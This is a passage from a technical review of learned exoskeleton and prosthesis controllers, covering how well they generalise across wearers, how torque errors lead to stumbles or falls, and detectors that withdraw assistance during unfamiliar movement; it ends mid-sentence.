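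A badly placed strap causes both kinds of shift. If a thigh sensor reads 5 degrees too high, a true angle of 15 degrees is recorded as 20. This shifts the readings and also pairs a reading of 20 with the moment that belongs to 15. Because 20 degrees is a common angle, the reading doesn't look wrong. Kang, Molinaro and colleagues (2022) simulated a motion sensor at nine places on the thigh and found no significant difference in how well software recognised the walking activity, in *Subject-Independent Continuous Locomotion Mode Classification for Robotic Hip Exoskeleton Applications*. That is reassuring for a designer choosing where to mount the sensor, but it is weaker evidence about a strap that slips after training, because simulated sensors do not slide over clothing.

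Readings from muscle electrodes are more easily disturbed. Gregory and Ren's *Intent Prediction of Multi-axial Ankle Motion Using Limited EMG Signals* (2019) used signals from three lower-leg muscles, and accuracy fell by up to 23 per cent when the signals departed from their best pattern. Bonyani, Soleymani and Wang's *User-Agnostic Adaptation of Human Locomotion Intent* lists tired limbs as another reason one person's signals change. A wearer's signals may therefore stop matching the training data within a single day.

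The effect of age is harder to isolate because few datasets cover a wide range of ages. Kang and colleagues developed their software with data from 20 people whose average age was 21. Older people tend to walk more slowly and take shorter steps, which is input shift. They also tend to do more of the work of walking at the hip and less at the ankle, so the same thigh motion may go with a different hip moment. Personal walking style, such as habitually leaning forward, has similar but smaller effects.

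### Impairments and walking aids

After a stroke, a person's two legs usually move differently from each other, and the affected leg moves differently from patient to patient. For *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait*, Weigend, Choe and colleagues (2025) recruited four male stroke survivors with the same side affected. Their comfortable speeds were between 0.5 and 0.8 metres a second, a wide range for such a similar group. The useful torque also differs. When researchers retrained the simulated controller in *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* on impaired bodies, it produced different assistance for the left and right legs, and the simulated gait became more symmetrical.

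Many people with cerebral palsy walk with their knees bent while the foot is on the ground, so their thigh muscles must work much harder to hold the body up. Some also tense the muscles on both sides of a joint at once, which stiffens it, so a push that easily moves a relaxed leg may have little effect. Inverse dynamics gives only the net moment, in which opposing muscles cancel out, so even a correct label does not show this stiffness.

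People with a leg amputation move the prosthesis through a socket, without the muscles that used to drive the missing joints. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* reports that software misclassified 5.9 per cent of able-bodied people's changes of activity, such as stepping from flat ground onto stairs. Earlier studies found about twice that rate for powered-prosthesis users in a nearly identical test. Error rates were comparable when people continued the same activity. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the effect of amputation, because the able-bodied participants wore no device and the prosthesis itself may account for some of the difference.

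Crutches are a clear case of label shift. Take someone of 75 kg standing on one bent leg, with the force from the ground passing 6 cm behind the knee. To stop the leg from folding, the muscles must produce about

736 N × 0.06 m ≈ 44 N m

If crutches carry 30 per cent of the weight, the torque falls to about 31 N m, even if every joint angle stays the same. Joint encoders would therefore miss the change, but a pressure insole would detect it. Scherpereel's network made errors during burpees for much the same reason.

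### Activities that look alike

The same conflict can occur within one person. Scherpereel found several non-repeating activities with similar joint movements but different hip and knee moments. Lifting an empty box and lifting a full one could be such a pair. A network given only joint angles will estimate a value between the two moments, as in the weighted average above, and more examples of both will not help it tell them apart. Muscle sensors and pressure insoles improved Scherpereel's estimates.

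*Architecture-independent analysis of task conflicts in data-driven end-to-end controllers* describes a way to look for these conflicts before training a network. It fits a statistical model to the sensor readings and torques of each activity at each point in the stride, then maps where similar readings go with contradictory torques. The amount of conflict correlated with the errors of the example networks the researchers trained. Designers can use such a map to choose sensors, which takes less work than training a network for every combination of sensors.

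Even in ordinary walking, strides on different slopes and at different speeds overlap somewhat. In *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay*, Song and Kang (2026) studied a hip exoskeleton whose only sensors were encoders. They reduced each of 16,623 strides to three numbers, two for the shape of the hip movement and one for its duration. These numbers separated the slopes and speeds with a score of 0.15, where 0 is no separation and 1 is perfect separation. Kang and colleagues met a similar problem when they left their gentlest slope, 7.8 degrees, out of training. The error was 10.8 per cent higher than when they left out a middling slope, because walking on a gentle slope looks so much like walking on the flat.

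### The wearer's own data against other people's

The clearest way to measure how much worse a controller performs without personal calibration is to train the same software twice, once on the wearer's own recordings and once on other people's. Researchers have done this most carefully with powered leg prostheses, whose software must recognise whether the user is on level ground, a slope or stairs.

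Bhakta, Camargo and colleagues recorded eight people with above-knee amputations on four slopes and four stair heights (*Machine Learning Model Comparisons of User Independent & Dependent Intent Recognition Systems*, 2020). A prosthetist had already tuned the prosthesis to each user, so only the recognition software was user-independent. Woodward, Simon and colleagues made the comparison with four experienced users (*Real-Time Adaptation of an Artificial Neural Network for Transfemoral Amputees*, 2022). The table shows how often each team's best version chose the wrong activity before any adaptation.

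| Study and situation | People | Own data | Other people's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhakta and colleagues, within an activity | 8 | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| Bhakta and colleagues, changing activity | 8 | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Woodward and colleagues, all steps | 4 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Woodward and colleagues, changing activity | 4 | 5.1% | 11.1% |

In each row, using other people's data at least doubled the error. Woodward and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant, but a test with four people can easily miss a threefold gap. Their error rates were lower partly because the task was easier. They counted walking uphill as level walking, because the prosthesis used the same settings for both, and standing still made up 38 per cent of the recorded activity.

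Errors also increased more in some activities than in others. In Bhakta and colleagues' study, errors in level walking rose from 1.8 to 4.0 per cent of steps, while errors in walking down a ramp rose from 7.6 to 28.9 per cent. Ramp descent was also a weakness in Woodward and colleagues' study, where the software misjudged 24.3 per cent of it with other people's data, nearly always as level walking, compared with 13.4 per cent with the user's own data. Level walking made up 62 per cent of the steps in Bhakta and colleagues' data, so the overall average mostly reflects the activity that the software handled best.

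Muscle signals widen the gap between new users and the people a controller was trained on. In Young, Simon and colleagues' *Classifying the intent of novel users during human locomotion* (2013), software trained on other prosthesis users recognised only 62 per cent of a new user's activities from mechanical sensors alone, and 48 per cent when muscle signals were added. After the researchers added a few of the new user's own level-walking trials to the training data, it recognised 83 per cent without muscle signals and 86 per cent with them. The muscle signals therefore helped only when the training data included some from the new user. Hariri and colleagues found a similar loss in recorded arm gestures, but not when people steered a cursor.

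Exoskeleton studies have less often directly compared controllers with and without the wearer's own data. Kang and colleagues cite a system by Lee and colleagues that chose the wrong activity 1.1 per cent of the time with the user's own data and 7.7 per cent without it. Kang and colleagues' own software was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time on people outside its training data, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between people. This may understate the error for a new wearer, because the researchers rescaled each signal before testing using that person's average and spread over the whole recording, which a device would not have at the wearer's first step. The participants also wore no exoskeleton.

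Estimating a slope may be easier. The network in *Real-Time User-Independent Slope Prediction Using Deep Learning* (2021) was trained on ten people. When it controlled a knee exoskeleton on three others, its slope estimates were off by an average of 1.5 degrees, and by 1.7 degrees on slopes outside the trained range.

More recent results are good for simple classification tasks. *Deep Learning Models Optimization for Gait Phase Identification from EMG Data* (2025) reports about 95 per cent accuracy in detecting from leg-muscle signals whether the foot is on the ground, for people not used in training. The hip exoskeleton in *Level ground and stair adaptation for hip exoskeletons* (2025) senses the surroundings and recognises flat ground and stairs without a learned model. Its accuracy in steady walking was between 95.7 and 99.7 per cent for each of its seven users. A staircase has the same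 shape for every user, so basing part of the decision on the surroundings instead of the body removes one source of variation between users. However, sensing the surroundings cannot provide the wearer's joint moment, and Bonyani and colleagues note that a camera may miss when someone standing still begins to walk.

### One badly served wearer in a good average

Suppose that two controllers each serve ten people, with these invented error rates:

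| Wearer | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 2% each | 5% each |
| 10 | 22% | 5% |
| Average | 4% | 5% |

Controller A has the lower average error rate, but over 3,000 steps a day it gives wearer 10 the wrong assistance on 660, compared with 150 under controller B. Many papers report the standard error, which is the standard deviation between people divided by the square root of the number of participants. For controller A, the standard deviation is 6.3 points and the standard error is 2.0. A reader who sees "4% ± 2%" is unlikely to suspect that one wearer's error rate is 22%.

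Something like this may have happened in Bhakta and colleagues' study. For steps within an activity, they report an error of 2.9 ± 0.5 per cent with the user's own data and 10.1 ± 3.2 per cent with other people's. If these ranges are standard errors, as in their charts, multiplying by the square root of eight gives standard deviations of about 1.4 and 8.9 points. Without personal data, the differences between users grew about sixfold, much more than the average error did. Since no error rate can be below zero, a standard deviation of 8.9 around an average of 10.1 suggests that the controller did far worse for one or two people than for the rest.

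### From healthy adults to patients

There is little direct evidence on how well joint-moment controllers trained on healthy people work for patients. Weigend and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet validated such controllers in clinical populations. Their network estimates the ankle moment from the exoskeleton's ankle encoder and three motion sensors on the leg. They first trained it on 12,710 strides by six healthy people in their twenties and thirties. They then trained it further on three stroke survivors and tested it on a fourth, repeating this step so that each of the four was the test person once.

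The average R² was 0.74, with a spread of 0.13. The squared error was therefore about a quarter of the variation in the joint moment, and nearer two fifths for someone 0.13 below the average. Healthy wearers of the hip-knee exoskeleton scored 0.83 to 0.85 in activities absent from training. The two results are not strictly comparable because the joints and sensors differ, but treadmill walking should have been the easier test. The network had trained on data from three other stroke survivors, all men with the left side affected, and would probably have done worse without any stroke data. The team also ran the controller on an exoskeleton worn by one stroke survivor on a treadmill. This shows that the controller can work in real time, but a test on one person is little evidence of how well it would work for the next patient.

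Song and Kang trained their gait phase software on 15 hours of walking by eleven able-bodied people. They then tested it, with corrections during wear, on able-bodied people imitating the gait of someone with one-sided weakness. Imitation is safer than testing patients and produces movement unlike the training data, but it tests mainly input shift. The imitators have normal strength, reflexes and balance, so an awkward push may affect them much less than it would a patient.

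### More people or more personal data

Training on more people reduces error, at least at first. Woodward and colleagues report that in Young and Hargrove's earlier study of eight prosthesis users, the error fell from 18 to 12 per cent as the number of people in the training data rose from one to seven. They argue that a large enough dataset should in theory work for anyone, but say nobody knows how many people that would take or how different they should be. Stroke survivors tire quickly, and those in Weigend and colleagues' study provided an average of 334 strides each, against 2,118 from each healthy participant. Data from healthy people can partly make up for this shortage, because a network can learn the general mechanics of a leg from the larger healthy group and then needs fewer patients to learn how they differ.

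Recording the same few people for longer helps much less. When Woodward and colleagues went from one training session to three, the error with the user's own data fell from 4.1 to 1.0 per cent, while the error with the three other users' data fell only from 4.2 to 2.9. At changes of activity, extra sessions with other people did not reduce the error, which stayed at about 11 per cent. Variety between people seems to matter more than hours of recording, but researchers can arrange another session with a willing participant much more easily than they can recruit a new participant with an unusual gait.

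Some of the remaining error is probably label shift, which more data cannot fix unless the sensors can distinguish people whose correct outputs differ. Personal data seems likely to remain necessary for muscle-signal control in people with amputations. The same may be true for stroke, although one study of four patients is too small to tell. The amount of personal data needed may be small. For Young and colleagues' prosthesis users, a few minutes of level walking provided most of the improvement. *User-Tailored Learning to Forecast Walking Modes for Exosuits* (2026) added ten minutes of a 28-year-old woman's own data to the training set for a test with her on stairs and level ground. That is far less than the 7.5 hours that Woodward and colleagues' participants averaged over three sessions, but a patient who tires after a few hundred steps may still find it hard to provide.

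## How a wrong or missing torque leads to a stumble or fall

Researchers usually count every wrong step equally when they report error rates, although wearers may not notice some errors and may fall because of others. The outcome depends on a chain of events that can take less than a second. The software estimates the wrong moment or activity, the motor produces the wrong torque, and the foot, knee or trunk moves somewhere the wearer did not expect. The wearer reacts, and either recovers within a few steps or falls. Researchers usually study the middle of this chain by deliberately making a device malfunction and measuring the next few steps, often with the wearer in a harness that would stop a fall.

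### Trips and loss of support

In walking, the body moves forward over one foot, and the other foot has to arrive in time to catch it. One measure of balance that Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, used is based on the extrapolated centre of mass:

X = x + v·√(l/g)

Here x is the position of the body's centre of mass, v its forward speed, l the length of the leg and g the acceleration due to gravity. For someone with a 0.9 m leg walking at 1.2 metres a second, X lies

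1.2 × √(0.9 / 9.81) ≈ 0.36 m

ahead of the centre of mass. To stop without taking another step, that person needs a foot at least that far forward.

In a trip, the foot stops while the trunk keeps moving. People usually lift the foot over the obstacle if it catches early in its swing, but put it down and step over with the other leg if it catches late. When a leg loses support, it folds under the body's weight, and the hips may drop before the other foot can take the load.

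Healthy adults recover from nearly all trips. When researchers tripped seven of them a total of 214 times, nobody fell. With the same apparatus, they tripped the sound leg of six people with above-knee prostheses, who fell after 15 of 26 stumbles. Trips in mid-swing caused the most falls. King, Eveld and colleagues (2024), in *Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users*, tripped the prosthetic leg instead, and describe falls from stumbling as prevalent in this group. Although obstacles caused these trips, not faulty controllers, the results show that recovery depends heavily on the wearer, so a torque error that makes a healthy adult stumble might make a prosthesis user fall.

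Assistance can go wrong in five main ways:

| Error | What the wearer gets | When it matters most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed assistance | No torque when expected | Push-off; any weight-bearing in a full-support device | Measured for push-off in healthy adults; inferred for full support |
| Mistimed assistance | The right torque, early or late | Just before and after the toe leaves the ground | Ankle angles measured; trips inferred |
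| Wrong direction | Torque against the intended movement | Weight-bearing on a prosthetic knee; swing at the hip | Measured for the knee; inferred for exoskeletons |
| Excess torque | The right direction, but too strong | While the foot bears weight | Measured for a prosthetic knee; inferred for exoskeletons |
| Oscillation | Torque that pushes back and forth | Standing and slow movement | Inferred |

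### Missing push-off

A missing torque is the simplest error to study. Wu, Baum and colleagues tested it in *Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations*, using powered boots that help push the foot down as it leaves the ground. Fifteen healthy people practised for 30 minutes with help on every stride, aiming each heel at a target 32 cm long. They then walked 1,900 strides on a treadmill. On 32 randomly chosen strides, one boot produced no torque.

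The wearers kept the same step length and width and hit the target as accurately as before. Their ankles pointed down less at push-off, probably because they had learned to leave part of the push to the motor, and they compensated by lifting the thigh further as the leg swung forward. The hip and knee returned to normal by the second stride after the error. The ankle took about five strides, partly because the boots restored the torque gradually.

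This is reassuring for healthy adults on a flat treadmill, but the team did not report how close the toe came to the ground and excluded people who used walking aids. Someone with weak hip muscles might not manage the extra lift.

Wu and Stirling, in *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics, Task Performance, and Perception*, then made the errors more frequent. Twenty-two healthy people walked with boots that missed 0, 2, 5, 7 or 10 per cent of strides. Half of them started with no errors and half with 10 per cent. After each missed stride, the boot gave 50 per cent of its usual torque and then 80 per cent, so each error cost the wearer the equivalent of

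1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 strides

of assistance. An error rate of 10 per cent therefore removed up to 17 per cent of the help.

Step length and width again changed little. Ten of the 22 people missed the target by too much, on average, in at least one trial. But four of them did so in their first trial with no errors, so missing torque cannot be the whole explanation. Wu and Stirling suggest that people drifted backwards on the treadmill. The errors had a clearer effect on the wearers' ratings, shown here as averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

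| Strides missed | Supports my actions | Predictable | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.98 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| 2% | 3.64 | 3.16 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 3.43 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| 7% | 3.57 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.53 | 2.14 |

Between 2 and 5 per cent, willingness to use the controller again fell below the neutral score of 3. Predictability also fell below 3 in this range, but 3 on that scale meant "moderately predictable", so a predictability score of 2.66 is less negative than the same score for willingness.

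*Emergent Gait Strategies Defined by Cluster Analysis When Using Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms* (Wu and Stirling, 2024) is a further analysis of the same people, examining their muscle activity on strides when the boots worked normally. Software sorted the walking patterns into five groups. People in four groups hit the target, one with little change in muscle activity and three by working harder. One of these three lifted the thigh about 2 degrees further than at the end of training and used a muscle at the front of the thigh 34 per cent more during the swing. In the earlier experiment, people had compensated at the hip only around a missed push, but here some did so all the time, apparently because they expected the next error.

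Wu and Stirling recommend that errors affect fewer than 5 to 7 per cent of strides, though the limit may be lower for early or late torque, which can affect foot clearance. They based this limit on effort and walking pattern, so it is not a safety limit. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a device would miss 75 pushes a day for someone who takes 1,500 strides. If one in 10,000 missed pushes caused a fall, that person would fall almost three times a year. The two experiments together included about 3,900 missed pushes, too few to detect a risk that small.

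### Early and late torque

Wearers can feel small changes in the timing of an exoskeleton's assistance. *Actuation Timing Perception of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton* (Peng, Acosta-Sojo and colleagues, 2022) tested healthy people, who walked five strides with one timing and five with another, then said whether the two were the same. The smallest change they could reliably notice averaged 2.8 per cent of a stride, or 28 milliseconds in a one-second stride. This threshold is approximate, since people also answered "different" for about a third of the identical pairs. Van der Kooij and colleagues report a gait phase error of about 5 per cent for free walking, which is still well above the threshold.

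Early torque pointed the foot down while it still carried weight. Late torque continued after the toe had left the ground, so the foot pointed further down at the start of the swing. On average, each delay of 1 per cent of a stride increased this downward angle by 2.35 degrees. The effect was about three times as large in the most responsive person as in the least responsive, so the same timing error may be harmless for one new wearer and a problem for another.

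These angles matter because the toe passes close to the floor. If the distance from ankle to toe is 0.2 m and the foot is roughly level, 5 degrees of unwanted downward rotation lowers the toe by

0.2 m × sin 5° ≈ 0.017 m

or 1.7 cm. In healthy adults on level ground, the toe typically clears the floor by only 1 to 2 cm at its lowest point in mid-swing, so this rotation could use up the whole clearance. At Peng and colleagues' average rate, a delay of about 2 per cent of a stride would be enough to cause it, which is less than the average wearer could notice.

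Peng and colleagues did not measure toe height, so the link between ankle angle and tripping is an inference. A trip may be less likely than the ankle angle alone would suggest, because the extra rotation was greatest in early swing, somewhat before the toe is usually lowest, and a wearer can also bend the knee more. But the boots' peak torque was only 0.225 N m/kg, about a third of that used in an earlier optimisation study, and a stronger motor could turn the foot further. Switching assistance off halfway through a push also mistimes the torque, which makes it harder to withdraw assistance safely.

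### The wrong activity on a powered knee

Helen Huang's group programmed a powered knee prosthesis to misidentify the wearer's activity and tested it on five able-bodied people, who wore it with an adaptor, and two people with above-knee amputations. According to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014), wearers often did not notice errors that were short or that occurred when the prosthesis carried no weight. Longer errors and errors under load were more noticeable. The most disturbing errors also greatly changed the mechanical work done at the knee:

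W = ∫ τ·ω dt

where τ is the torque and ω the speed at which the knee turns. The change is the work done with the error minus the work done without it.

The group's pilot test, with one able-bodied man on a treadmill, gives an idea of how long an error must last to make a user feel unstable. Errors lasting 100 milliseconds never made him feel unstable. At 200 milliseconds, all three types of error made him feel unstable if they came soon after the heel landed. When the controller mistook level walking for an uphill ramp at this point, the knee bent too far under his weight. When it mistook walking for standing early in the swing, the knee did not bend enough. Errors late in the swing did not make him feel unstable even when they lasted 300 milliseconds.

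Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015), in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, studied what happens when a prosthesis switches to the correct mode at the wrong time. Five able-bodied people and two people with amputations walked on and off an 8-degree ramp while an operator switched the knee's settings at one of ten points over two strides. For the able-bodied wearers, switching was safe from just before the prosthetic foot left the old surface until it landed on the new one. Earlier or later switches made some of them unstable.

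The change in work that wearers could tolerate depended strongly on the part of the stride. When able-bodied people walked onto the upward ramp, a change of 0.007 joules per kilogram (about 0.5 joules for a 75 kg person) was outside the tolerable range while they stood on the prosthesis alone, but a change of 0.094 joules per kilogram (about 7 joules) was within it during the swing.

One trial shows how an error at the knee can affect the rest of the body. A man with an amputation walked down a ramp onto level ground, and his prosthetic knee switched too late and bent too far. About 400 milliseconds after the switch, his whole-body rotation went outside its normal range, and he reported feeling unstable.

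Nobody had to stop in any of the 840 ramp transitions. The experiments therefore measured how wrong settings disturb balance and how wearers recover, but not how often such errors cause falls. Every wearer had at least ten hours of training, and the researchers had tuned the knee to each of them. A new user of an uncalibrated prosthesis would have neither. The researchers did not test stairs. According to *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, confusing two very different activities, such as level walking and stair descent, tends to be much more critical than confusing similar ones. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* gives the top of a staircase as an example of where an error is more likely to cause injury.

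### Torque in the wrong direction and too much torque

Naseri and colleagues disturbed a powered prosthetic knee while seven people with above-knee amputations walked on level ground. The prosthesis added a bending or straightening torque for 200 milliseconds while its foot was on the ground. Just after the heel lands, the knee normally has to resist bending, so an added bending torque acts in the wrong direction, and an added straightening torque acts in the right direction but is too strong.

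Both disturbances lowered the body. The pressure under the prosthetic foot, which normally moves smoothly from heel to toe, stalled or moved backwards. Yet step length and several standard measures of balance stayed within their normal variation, even when users called the disturbance medium or large. Naseri and colleagues suggest that a quick movement of the other leg can hide the effect on whole-body measures. An engineer who monitored only those measures could miss errors that worry the user.

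The disturbance had similar effects whether it came just after the heel landed or once the prosthetic leg carried the body alone. But the researchers had adjusted its strength at each point to produce chosen levels of perceived severity, so this result doesn't show that the same torque is equally dangerous at both times.

For a hip exoskeleton, a rough calculation gives an idea of the effect. The earlier estimate for the hip-knee device put a large error at about 10 N m. Suppose that this torque opposes the forward swing of a straight leg for a tenth of a second. The leg of a 75 kg adult has a moment of inertia of about 3 kg m² around the hip, so it slows by

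10 N m × 0.1 s / 3 kg m² ≈ 0.33 rad/s

If the foot lands 0.2 seconds later and the wearer makes no correction, the leg is about 0.08 radians (5 degrees) behind. With a 0.9 m leg, the foot lands roughly 7 cm short. Most healthy people could probably correct for this, but 7 cm is a fifth of the 36 cm in the balance example.

When the foot is on the ground, the leg cannot swing freely, so more of any excess hip torque tips the trunk. Because the trunk is heavy, it starts moving slowly, but the wearer then needs more effort to bring it back.

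### Oscillation between person and device

A single wrong torque ends, but a delayed response can keep producing new ones. Suppose that a motor tries to hold a joint in place like a spring of stiffness K, but responds to the joint angle θ after a delay Δ. For short delays, the torque is approximately

τ = −K·θ(t − Δ) ≈ −K·θ(t) + K·Δ·θ̇(t)

The last term pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving, which is the opposite of damping. With a stiffness of 50 N m per radian and a delay of 0.1 seconds, this term adds 5 N m of torque for each radian per second of joint velocity. If the limb's own damping is weaker than this, each swing will be larger than the one before. The wearer's reflexes are also delayed, so the person and the motor can each overcorrect for the other.

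Oscillation needs several cycles to build up, and footfalls interrupt it during walking, so standing and slow crouching are probably riskier. The closest evidence from a learned controller is Scherpereel's network trained only on simulated sensors, which was too unstable to run on a wearer. Instability is therefore a practical problem, but this result doesn't show how an oscillating device would affect the wearer's balance.

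### When the motors hold the wearer up

The people in Wu and Stirling's experiments could stand without their boots. In a full-support device, losing torque can itself cause a collapse. The earlier example of a 75 kg person standing on one bent leg required 44 N m at the knee. If paralysed muscles cannot supply it and the motor stops, only friction in the gears or a brake can keep the knee from folding. An unsupported body falls half a metre in

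√(2 × 0.5 / 9.81) ≈ 0.32 s

A folding leg takes longer, especially at first, but the wearer cannot use that time to take a recovery step.

Losing power is most dangerous when the knees are bent under load, as in rising from a chair. A straight knee may hold without power, because it can rest against a mechanical stop if the body's weight passes in front of the joint. These conclusions come from mechanics, since an experiment that cut the power while someone depended on it would be hard to justify.

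### Failed grips

A hand device fails differently, by dropping or crushing an object. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) cites estimates of 4,000 to 7,000 grasps a day, so an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 40 to 70 failed grasps a day. Most would be a nuisance, but dropping a cup of hot coffee might burn someone.

Chang and colleagues gave nine healthy people a forearm-worn gripper that either a motor or the wearer's wrist could close. The wearers moved 81 foam blocks. For 12 of the middle 27, the motor stopped after 20 to 60 per cent of the movement needed to secure the block. Wearers waited for it to stop, then finished the grip with their wrist. They dropped no more than one block per round of nine on average, and the motor's errors did not significantly increase drops.

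The wearers could recover because the motor held its position and their wrists worked. Someone with a paralysed wrist might not be able to complete the grip. The team also did not test a gripper that squeezes too hard or one that opens too early, which could drop the object before the wearer reacts.

### Trust after an error

*Measuring Trust for Exoskeleton Systems* (Stirling, Wu and Peng, 2024) distinguishes the trust people report from the trust they show in their behaviour. People who trust an exoskeleton too much may wear it where it is unsuitable, while those who trust it too little may tense their muscles against it or change how they walk.

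In Chang and colleagues' experiment, wearers' reported trust fell during the errors and returned to its earlier level once the gripper worked reliably. But wearers still applied force more quickly at the start of each transfer than before the errors. They had also become faster at the task, so practice may explain some of this change.

Walking habits recovered more slowly. In Wu and Stirling's experiment, 11 people began with a 10 per cent error rate, and about ten of them were still walking in more effortful ways when the rate had dropped to 2 per cent or zero. In the first experiment, with errors on 1.7 per cent of strides, behaviour did not differ between early and late strides. Frequent errors at the start may do more lasting harm than occasional ones later. This is a concern for devices meant to work immediately, because a new wearer has no earlier good experience with them.

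The extra effort might also cause a learned controller to make more errors, because lifting the thigh higher or stiffening the ankle could produce sensor readings that were rare in its training data. These experiments could not test this, because the boots missed strides at a fixed rate no matter how people walked.

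## Detecting unfamiliar movement and switching assistance off

A learned controller computes a torque whatever its wearer is doing. If someone in a powered ankle exoskeleton sits on a bench and taps a foot, a controller trained only on walking still estimates a position in the stride, and the motor may push. One remedy is to run a second program that compares the current sensor readings with the training data and withdraws assistance when they differ too much. Researchers call readings that resemble the training data in-distribution and all others out-of-distribution. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) report the most complete trial of this idea so far, conducted outdoors on people wearing powered boots.

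### Why a network always produces an output

A trained network applies a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple curves, so it produces an estimate from any list of numbers of the right length. Training adjusts the weights until the output is right for the recorded examples, but does not constrain the output for other inputs. For example, two curves might fit a set of measurements equally well, all made at walking speeds between 1 and 2 metres a second. The curves would nearly coincide at 1.5 metres a second but might be far apart at 4, where there are no measurements to show which is more accurate.

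The output also tends to look normal. Tourk and colleagues' networks estimate the sine of the gait phase, and their last step squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. A wearer who is lying down therefore gets a value that could belong to an ordinary stride. Classifiers have a similar weakness, because they usually turn their raw scores z into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

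and these always add up to 1. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Multi-Terrain Locomotion Recognition and Knee-Exoskeleton Assistance for Load Carrying*, describe a knee exoskeleton that chooses between level walking, walking up a ramp and climbing stairs. With raw scores of 8, 3 and 2, this formula would give level walking a probability of 99 per cent, even if the wearer were sitting down. It has no place for "none of these".

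### Seven networks that should agree

Tourk and colleagues' detector relies on networks trained on the same data, which can give different outputs for inputs unlike that data. The training data came from nine people who walked and jogged on a treadmill at various speeds and slopes, with the boots' motors on and off. The boots record 16 signals, each 175 times a second, covering the acceleration and rotation of each boot and the angle and speed of each ankle.

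The team trained seven temporal convolutional networks on the same task. From the last second of readings, each estimates the sine of the gait phase for the left leg, l, and the right leg, r. (The sine avoids the jump from 100 per cent to 0 when the heel lands.) The uncertainty score is the average variance of the estimates:

Ψ = ½ [ Var(l₁, …, l₇) + Var(r₁, …, r₇) ]

If the seven estimates for a leg all lie between 0.58 and 0.62, their variance is about 0.0001. If they are −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, it is about 0.3. Using more than seven networks did not improve the results.

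A separate gait phase estimator still controls the motors, and the score only determines whether their torque reaches the ankle. The team set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on the training data, so that the detector would reject 0.5 per cent of that data. When a score exceeds the threshold, the motors unspool their belts and the boots neither help nor resist.

Individual scores fluctuate, so the software smooths them over 88 readings, or half a second. It used a running average in tests on recordings and a running median outdoors. A median changes only when more than half of the values in its window have changed, so the median alone delays the response to a new movement by a quarter of a second.

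Setting the threshold from the training data alone could, in principle, let another laboratory copy the method without recording every unfamiliar movement people might make. However, Tourk and colleagues did use unfamiliar movements by three people to compare designs and adjust settings during development.

### Four other detectors

The team tested four alternative detectors on recordings of three new people. A detector can err by withdrawing help from someone who is walking normally (a false alarm) or by leaving it on during a movement that the controller never learned (a miss).

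Tourk and colleagues do not list these rates directly, but they follow from two reported figures, recall and Youden's J-statistic:

J = recall + specificity − 1

The paper's results are consistent only if recall means the share of familiar windows that the detector accepts, not the share of unfamiliar windows that it catches, as the text defines it. Removing stairs from the outdoor results left recall at exactly 90.1 per cent, although stairs counted as unfamiliar and the detector often misclassified them. If recall measures familiar windows, specificity is the share of unfamiliar windows caught, and the precision figures also agree with the paper's statement that 80.1 per cent of the recorded windows were unfamiliar. Under the text's definition, only about 19 per cent could have been unfamiliar.

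| Detector | False alarms | Misses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven gait phase networks | 3.8% | 3.9% | 92.3% |
| One-class support vector machine | 1.8% | 13.1% | 85.1% |
| Seven networks with a synthetic target | 0.6% | 28.5% | 70.9% |
| Generative adversarial network | 31.3% | 5.7% | 63.0% |
| Autoencoder | 5.3% | 36.2% | 58.5% |

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Here it rebuilt sitting and standing very well, because a nearly constant signal is easy to copy, although engineers usually expect unfamiliar data to be rebuilt badly. The team therefore measured how sparse the training examples were around each new example in compressed form. This gave a J of 84.9 per cent on the development recordings, which fell to 58.5 per cent on new people and activities.

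In the adversarial network, one part generates false sensor readings while another learns to tell them from real ones. The second part kept outperforming the first, and the results depended heavily on the settings. The finished detector classified jogging as unfamiliar, although the training data contained plenty of it.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training examples. It performs poorly on inputs as large as the 2,800 numbers in one second of readings, so the team reduced them to 20, which kept 58 per cent of the variation. The detector worked well, but only after the team searched through nine ways of preparing the data and ten detector settings. A default setting did no better than chance on the same data. The search also needed examples of unfamiliar movement, which a one-class method is supposed to do without.

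The synthetic target was an attempt to avoid the need for gait phase labels. Its seven networks estimated how strongly the sensor signals correlated with one another. They separated familiar from unfamiliar movement almost as well as the gait phase networks, but the threshold from the training data was poorly placed, and choosing one afterwards raised J to 89.5 per cent. This version matters most for joint-moment controllers, because many of the activities they assist have no gait phase.

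### Outdoors with three new people

Three other people then walked a circuit on the Northeastern University campus with the motors on. They climbed stairs, sat on a bench, stepped off a kerb, opened a bin with a foot pedal and hung from a railing with their feet off the ground. Three outside observers used video to mark when each person walked or jogged for at least two steps, and everything else counted as unfamiliar. All three observers agreed on 88 per cent of the recording.

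The J-statistic fell from 92.3 to 74.4 per cent, while another common measure, F1, hardly moved, from 90.3 to 89.3 per cent. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of accepted windows that really were familiar:

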